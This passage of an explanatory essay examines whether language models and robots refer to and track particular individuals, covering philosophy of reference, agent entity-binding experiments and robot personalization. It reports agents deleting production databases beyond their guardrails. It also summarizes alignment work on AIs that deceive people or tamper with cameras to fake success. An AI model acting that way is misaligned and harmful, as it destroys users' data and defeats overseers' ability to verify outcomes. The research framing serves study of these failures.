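Goodman and Aidan Gray respond that the mind can do mental filing without having mental files. In their view, it treats certain representations as being about the same thing but need not store them in a container. P. F. Strawson had already suggested a map as an alternative picture in 1974, with a dot for each individual and lines connecting the dots to facts and to one another.

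This version fits transformers better because researchers can look for evidence that the model treats two mentions or two sightings as the same individual, without having to find a container in the activations.

### Names in a language model's output

A language model trained only on text has never seen any of the people it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to an intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argue that even if the octopus used the word "coconut" perfectly, it would not know what the word means, because it could not connect the word to coconuts.

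Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the causal view to reply that reference does not require this ability. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though the description he believes fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would not refer to anyone. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because it has a history that leads back to him. The text used to train a language model has such a history too.

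Speakers can also rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still say something false if they call an elm a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to converse fairly normally, most people would accept that Izzy's words referred to things outside the chamber.

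Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have settled the matter, because Kripke's account requires somebody who learns a name to intend to use it for the same bearer as the person they learned it from. If you hear about Napoleon and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of it no longer refers to the emperor. They leave open whether a language model can have even a minimal version of this intention.

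Koch argues that a language model can use a name to refer without intending to follow earlier speakers' use of it. That intention matters because it keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and training does the same by making a model use words as people used them in the training text. Even people do not form a new intention each time they use a name they have learned. They only have to avoid deciding to use it for something else. According to Millière and Buckner, Jessica Pepp goes further and holds that mechanical repetition can be enough for a name to refer.

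New names are harder to explain. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that models seem able to name things they have just made, such as part of a picture built from typed characters. No earlier human use connects such a name to the thing it names. They suggest that a model may count as having the necessary intention if attributing that intention to it best explains its behaviour.

Koch's argument and the one by Mandelkern and Linzen are about words, not the system that produces them. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, although the encyclopedia does not think about him. Even if both arguments succeed, they do not show that a model has an internal record of Peano as an individual.

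### The case against reference

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the causal argument covers only a narrow range of words, mainly names and terms for natural kinds such as "water". What "here", "now" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking, where and when, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. They first accept the argument for names, but later deny that a model's words refer, because they think people, rather than words, refer. They also acknowledge a problem with denying reference. If "Peano" refers to nobody in a biography written by a model, the biography contains false statements about Peano only as readers interpret it.

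Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue, first, that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. She has said something false, even if everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat. Second, they argue that language models lack such intentions because they process numbered pieces of text and learn only to predict the next piece. On their account, the outputs seem meaningful because readers supply "ersatz meaning".

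They also argue that a model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a famous boxer were the main source of that vector, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

This part of their argument relies on a mistaken view of how transformers work. The name starts with the same vector every time, but later layers change it according to the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research in which a model's vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by meaning. In the box task, Llama usually distinguished between two pills. Training a model on prediction also doesn't show that it represents only which words tend to follow which. Millière and Buckner call that inference the *redescription fallacy*.

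However, telling two Muhammads apart does not determine which real people the representations are about. Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that writes the same texts as English speakers but means something different by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights. Supporters of the causal view can accept this. In Hilary Putnam's *Twin Earth* example, two communities use the word "water" in the same way for liquids that look alike, but the word refers to a different liquid in each community because its history is different. The two sides still disagree about whether history is enough without an intention.

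*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the journal *nonsite.org*, looks for the intention in the model's designers. It rejects Koch's account, arguing that training uses human writing only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count the word "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books mean. According to the essay, the outputs can still be true or false because the designers built the system to give true answers, just as a thermostat can display the right temperature without intending anything.

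The comparison with counting is weak because the number of "and"s would be the same if the books were about somebody else, whereas what a model writes about Peano depends on what people have written about him. The essay also supports its description of training with ChatGPT's own explanations, which are poor evidence.

A better example in the essay is a father and son, both named Samuel, who share an email account. An automated message from their bank to "Samuel" refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank had either in mind. But it refers to him because he filled in a form that linked a particular bank account to himself. A designer's general intention that a chatbot should give true answers contains no such link to an individual. That link has to come from the training text or the conversation, so this view also depends on a causal connection.

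### Grounding through training

The *vector grounding problem* is whether a network's internal states can be about things in the world if the network has learned only from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that such a state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and that training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

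Text can meet the first condition because the people who write it live in the world and respond to it. The second is harder to meet. The main argument that models can meet it concerns the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it favours states that carry information about the world, since accuracy depends on how the world is. A more tentative argument is that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

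On this account, a model's states can refer to things without a camera or a robot body, and having either one does not guarantee that they do. If a language model only translates requests into commands for a separate controller, the robot's movements do not help the model's states refer to anything. In recent remarks, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which are trained on a combination of images, the state of the robot's body and the robot's actions. Training selects some of these models' internal states because they help the robot achieve a particular result. Those states may still represent the world in ways that do not match human concepts.

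Training through action does not by itself produce reference to individuals, though. If any matching mug counts as a success, the robot can succeed without representing the user's mug separately from a copy. Training would have to count only the mug the user pointed to, even after somebody had moved it among identical ones.

### Referring to a thing without being able to find it

On the causal view, a word can refer to something its user cannot track. Luke refers to Peano without being able to tell Peano from Gödel. The woman at Santore and Shapiro's cocktail party can say "my glass is on that counter" and mean her own glass, even though she does not know which one it is. A model that loses the ball in a shell game or drops the second pill from its answer may still use words that refer. Its failure shows that it cannot tell which object is which, but showing that its words are about nothing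 in particular would take more evidence.

Tracking matters more for things without names. Someone who confuses elms with beeches can rely on experts, but usually nobody else tracks which cup on a table is which. A system's record of a cup depends entirely on its own contact with the cup. If the system switches to another cup, its record combines information from both, and on Evans's view the record may eventually refer to the second one.

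Tracking lets a system tell which of the objects present is meant. Training text can connect the name "Peano" to the mathematician, but it cannot determine what "this cup" refers to in a room the model has just been shown. A system that has followed the cup can point to it, while a woman at a party who has lost track of her glass can only say that one of the glasses is hers.

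## Checking whether a goal reaches the intended individual

Suppose you ask a robot to wash your cup, and an identical cup is standing next to it. If the robot has lost track of yours, it may wash the other one and report that the job is done. This link between tracking and goals can be written out as an argument. It draws on ideas from several fields, and no single author has put it in this form:

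1. Only facts about one particular thing can satisfy a goal about that individual. Washing a perfect copy of your cup does not achieve the goal of washing yours.
2. To pursue such a goal reliably among look-alikes, a system needs an internal state that stays attached to the intended individual.
3. A system with only labels has no such state.
4. The goals of such a system are therefore, at most, about whatever fits the label.

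Step 1 is true by definition, but it covers only goals that single out a particular object. A robot that has to bring "a cup" succeeds with any cup. Tracking can still be useful for goals that don't single out an object. For example, a robot that has to wash every cup needs to know which ones it has already washed.

Step 2 is the weakest, because something outside the model can carry an object's identity. If an office puts a number on each cup, a robot that reads "17" doesn't have to remember where cup 17 has been. Record keys in a customer database serve the same purpose. In the Track, Then Bind method, a separate tracker followed the cups for the language model. The attached state therefore has to exist somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the neural network.

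These outside identifiers also have weaknesses. A serial number stays with its object, but a file path identifies a location, so if somebody swaps two files, each path leads to the wrong one. A record key identifies a record, which may contain the wrong person's details. And when a user says "Alex", something still has to connect the Alex they mean to the right key.

Step 3 is also true by definition, but the shell games and the two pills showed that some models do more than assign labels. A model may track individuals in one task and rely on labels in another, so the step applies to a model's performance on a particular task.

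Step 4 is too strong, because on the causal view of reference, a system can have a goal about one particular cup without being able to tell which cup it is. The argument does support a weaker conclusion. Even if a system's goal refers to one particular object, a system with only labels cannot reliably pursue that object among look-alikes. It will behave like a system whose goal can be met with any object that fits the label.

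Even perfect tracking doesn't show that a goal reaches the intended individual. The tracker may have started with the wrong cup, or its goal may concern the camera image instead of the cup itself.

### Two customers called Alex Kim

In this made-up example, a goal seems to succeed every time but fails half the time. A company has two customers called Alex Kim, with record keys 4071 and 4072. One of them phones about an order, and each is equally likely to be the caller. A support worker tells an AI system to "refund Alex Kim's last order". The system searches for the name, finds both records, picks one at random and issues the refund. To check its work, it searches for a refund to Alex Kim.

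| Caller | Record refunded | Has an Alex Kim received a refund? | Has the caller received a refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4071 | 4071 | Yes | Yes |
| 4071 | 4072 | Yes | No |
| 4072 | 4071 | Yes | No |
| 4072 | 4072 | Yes | Yes |

The system's check succeeds in all four cases, but since the cases are equally likely, the caller gets the money only half the time. Always picking the first record would not help. If the worker passed on the record key, the system would get every case right without tracking anyone.

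Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a share $q$ of requests involve a name that two customers share, and the system handles all other requests correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

With $q = 2\%$, the system is right 99% of the time. An auditor who compares 100 random refunds with the phone records has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of finding no mistakes, and one who checks by name will never find any. But if an auditor tries ten requests that all involve shared names, a system that guesses has a $(1/2)^{10} \approx 0.1\%$ chance of getting them all right.

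### The right tool and the wrong Alex

Language models that act through tools, for example by sending emails or editing files, are known as *agents*. Developers usually test whether an agent chooses the right tool. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested whether it also applies the tool to the right thing. If $t$ is the tool that an agent uses and $e$ the person, event or document it acts on, and $t^*$ and $e^*$ are the correct ones, then an *entity binding failure* is a case in which

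$$t = t^* \quad \text{and} \quad e \neq e^*.$$

The researchers wrote 60 tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted each task with each of six methods, for 1,800 runs. The first four methods in the table required the agent to act, while the last two let it ask a question or hold back instead.

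| Method | Acted correctly | Acted on the wrong thing | Asked or held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| See only tools relevant to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| See only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| See a list of possible targets | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act only if one target is clearly the best match | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Record evidence for the target before acting | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

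The agents chose the right tool in every run. Giving them fewer tools to choose from hardly reduced the number of wrong targets they chose, and listing the possible targets did not reduce it at all.

The mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of task. When several people or things shared a name, agents acted on the wrong one in 20% of runs, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. When timing determined which calendar event was the right one, the four methods that required action failed in 90% to 100% of runs. Agents typically moved an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself. When the request did not determine a target, as with "delete the old launch plan" when several old plans were on file, agents nearly always deleted one anyway. They made no mistakes with different versions of a document or near-duplicate records, presumably because the records contained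 details that settled which one was meant.

The overall rate of about a quarter depends on the mix of tasks. Going by the published percentages, models that acted directly made 78 mistakes in 300 runs. Of these, 40 came from the eight tasks about timing and 25 from the five tasks with no right target, where the researchers counted any action as a mistake. Without those five tasks, the rate falls to 19%. All five models failed all eight timing tasks, so the wording of the tasks or the choice of correct answer may be partly to blame. Suresh Babu and Indukuri warn that their rates do not measure how common such mistakes are in real offices.

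The two methods that prevented wrong actions put a check between choosing a tool and using it. In the abstract version of this check, the agent gives each possible target $e$ a score $s(e)$ for how well it fits the request. It may act on the best match, $e_1$, only if

$$s(e_1) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(e_1) - s(e_2) > \delta,$$

where $e_2$ is the second-best match. The first condition rules out poor matches, and the second rules out near-ties. Suppose Alex Chen scores 0.80 and Alex Kumar 0.75, with $\tau = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Chen is a good enough match but not far enough ahead, so the agent should ask whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. In the experiment, the researchers asked the models to make these comparisons in words and did not calibrate any numerical scores.

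Compared with acting directly, the first of the two checks prevented 26 wrong actions per 100 runs, but it also prevented at least 42 correct ones. Agents held back in 68.3% of runs, although only 8.3% of the tasks had no right target. The researchers report that agents never asked unnecessarily, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if they had classed the task as unambiguous. They also did not simulate the user's replies, so many of the missing correct actions might have needed only one short answer. This trade-off is sensible for risky actions such as deleting a file, but less so for opening one.

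Designers of household robots have arrived at similar rules. The instructions in *CarryOn* (2026) forbid a robot to substitute another object for its target, because nobody can undo an action on the wrong object later in the task. If the robot can't find the target, it fails quickly and somebody can correct it. When the target is out of view and the robot has no record of its location, it must first look in one of the possible places. *EgoAsk* (2026) addresses an earlier problem, learning which cup belongs to the user. Its system sees through the user's smart glasses and might ask about a cup while the user pours coffee into it. The robot records the answer, such as "This is my cup; I use it for coffee every morning". The answer identifies the cup at that moment, but the robot still has to recognise it later.

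Computer systems also contain many deliberate look-alikes, such as the copies of live systems that engineers use to test changes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for the test version and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data.

An incident in April is less clear. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, a rental management platform. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent as saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. If so, it may have picked the target it intended and misjudged what else the command would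 delete. However, a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

### When a goal follows the picture

The agents in these examples at least acted on real records. Researchers in AI *alignment*, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have studied a deeper version of the problem, in which a goal may not refer to anything in the world. Their examples include both individuals and kinds.

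John Wentworth calls one version *The Pointers Problem*. People's models of the world contain *latent variables*, which are things they infer instead of observing directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In Wentworth's account, human values depend on these inferred things and not on what people see. If $X$ stands for everything in a person's model, including the latent variables, the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

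$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid a],$$

the expected value of $u(X)$ given that action. But the person wants $u(X)$ itself to be high, not just the estimate. An AI that is supposed to help could raise the estimate by deceiving the person.

In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn to keep mass killings out of the news instead of preventing them.

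To avoid this, the AI needs to know what in the world, if anything, each latent variable corresponds to. If somebody cares about the happiness of ghosts, the variable for ghosts probably corresponds to nothing. The concept "tree" corresponds to a pattern that many things share, so it concerns a kind. Wentworth also mentions hoping that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. That hope is about an individual, and whoever holds it may never learn whether it came true. An AI could send photographs of a happy look-alike, which would make the hope seem more likely to have come true without fulfilling it.

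The *diamond maximiser* is a thought experiment about designing a program that turns as much matter as possible into diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal concerns a kind of thing rather than an individual, so any diamond counts and the program never has to tell one from another. The difficulty, called *ontology identification*, is finding diamonds in the program's model of the world when that model can change. Suppose the designers write a rule that counts diamonds in a model whose basic parts are atoms. If the program later adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, carbon atoms are no longer among the basic parts, and the rule no longer counts anything.

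*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to carry a goal over. If $U_{\text{old}}$ assigns a value to each state of the old model, and $\phi$ translates states of the new model into states of the old one, the new goal is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(\phi(s)).$$

The translation $\phi$ should make the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. It may depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states. This suits a goal about diamonds in general, but if two identical mugs play the same part in the new model, swapping them leaves its structure unchanged, so the method can't identify which one is yours. The model would have to include something that differs between them, such as their histories.

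*Natural Latents* (2025) gave conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to translate into another's, even if the conditions hold only approximately. This could help an AI share the human concept of a mug, but that concept does not determine which mug you meant.

A diamond in a vault is the clearest alignment example of a goal about an individual object. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries about AI systems that search for plans and judge them by what cameras will show. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* points out that some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is really happening. In a passage that *core assumptions of elk* quotes, the system protects a diamond, and a plan too complicated for people to follow might have replaced the diamond with a fake.

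ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way to detect this:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really stayed in the vault.
2. Find out what inside the prediction model makes it predict an unchanged picture in those cases. Roughly, the model might represent light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. In a new case, check whether the model predicts the picture for the same reason.

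If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. The original arrangement persists because it withstands small disturbances, whereas the replica is there because somebody engineered a huge disturbance to produce the same arrangement. The method thus distinguishes the original from a perfect copy by their histories, as Pylyshyn and Storm's participants did with their crosses.

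ARC also proposes a small test in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. A *glider* is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor is at position (25, 25) and another is at (75, 75). A single glider takes $50 \times 4 = 200$ steps to travel from the first to the second, but two different gliders could trigger the sensors with the same delay. A system that examines the prediction model would have to tell whether the model is predicting one glider or two, much like the question Xu and Carey put to infants with a toy behind a screen.

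When ARC published the proposal, it had not yet satisfactorily defined an "explanation" of a model's prediction, and it was unsure whether anyone could find such explanations for large models. The proposal is useful here because it gives a precise sense in which a goal could be about this diamond instead of a picture of it.

Goals can also refer to their owner. In *On my AI Fable*, Phil Goetz asks what happens if an AI copies human values that contain such references. When people say that they care about humans, the value could take three forms:

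| What people care about | What an AI that copied it would care about |
|---|---|
| Humans, whatever they are like | Humans |
| Whoever fits some description, such as being able to suffer | Anyone who fits it, perhaps including AIs |
| "Us" | AIs |

Goetz thinks that human values mostly take the third form. A robot that made the same mistake would hear "bring my cup" and look for its own. But the danger arises only if the AI copies the form of the value, and an AI that learns by watching people could just as well record that people care about humans. None of the three forms is about one particular person, since even the first concerns humanity as a whole.

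### Five changes to the target

A practical way to check for these problems is to give a system a goal about one particular thing and enough evidence to identify it, then change the situation and see what the system pursues.

| Change | With a mug | With a customer record | Sign that the goal follows something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate it | Put an identical mug on the table | Add another customer with the same name | The system accepts either one |
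| Rename it | Move a name sticker from your mug to the other | Change the customer's name and give the old name to another customer | The system follows the name |
| Move it | Slide your mug away and put the other in its place | Move the record and put another at its old address | The system goes to the old place |
| Hide it | Cover your mug and leave the other in view | Archive the record so that a search finds only the other | The system settles for the one it can see |
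| Replace it with a copy | Take your mug away in plain sight and leave a perfect copy | Delete the record and create an identical one with a new key | The system carries on as if nothing had happened |

The changes are most informative when combined. If you only duplicate the mug, the system can still find yours by its position, and if you only move it, the system can use its appearance. If you do both, as in a shell game, neither its original position nor its appearance is enough to identify it. The system also needs a way to learn of each change, such as watching the move or reading a log.

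Asking for clarification or holding back should be scored separately from success and failure. Either is the right response when the evidence does not determine the target, but a system that asked every time would be of little use, even though it would never choose the wrong mug. The check also needs a control in which the goal specifies a kind of object rather than an individual. After "bring me a mug", the system should accept the copy. If it still accepts only the original, something other than the request is causing it to select that mug.

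An experimenter can test whether a goal concerns the object or a sensor reading by changing each separately. The experimenter first replaces the mug with a copy that looks the same to the camera, and lets the system learn of the swap in another way, such as from a scale under the table. The experimenter then leaves the mug alone and changes the camera picture, again letting the system know. A system whose goal concerns the mug should react to the swap but not move the mug to correct the altered picture, while a system whose goal concerns the picture should ignore the swap and move the mug to correct the picture.

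*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* reports a partial version of the first change, in which a robot controller called π0.5 had to choose a user's object from among three of the same kind. In five simulated tasks, it chose correctly in 30% to 40% of trials, about what guessing would achieve. Adding a written description of the object raised this to between 38% and 52%. The objects differed slightly in appearance, so the experiment did not test whether π0.5 could follow one of several identical objects.

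The best method compared the scene with about five photographs of the user's object, tinted the matching object in the camera picture, and changed the instruction from "my cup" to, for example, "the red cup". A tracker kept the tint on the same object as things moved. On a real robot arm, this raised the share of correct choices from 30% to 80%. The controller still followed a label, but the tracker made sure the label fitted only one object.

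A system that chooses the wrong object may have lost track of the target, or it may still identify the target correctly but pursue something else. A test can distinguish these by asking the system to point out the original just before it acts. If it can't, tracking has failed. If it points to the right mug and then picks up the other, the problem is in how recognition guides action. The same robot experiments included a case like this. The controller learned a special word for each user's object, and in question-and-answer tests it recognised the object over 95% of the time. When it had to choose the object with the robot arm in the simulated tasks, it was right in only 40% to 55% of trials.
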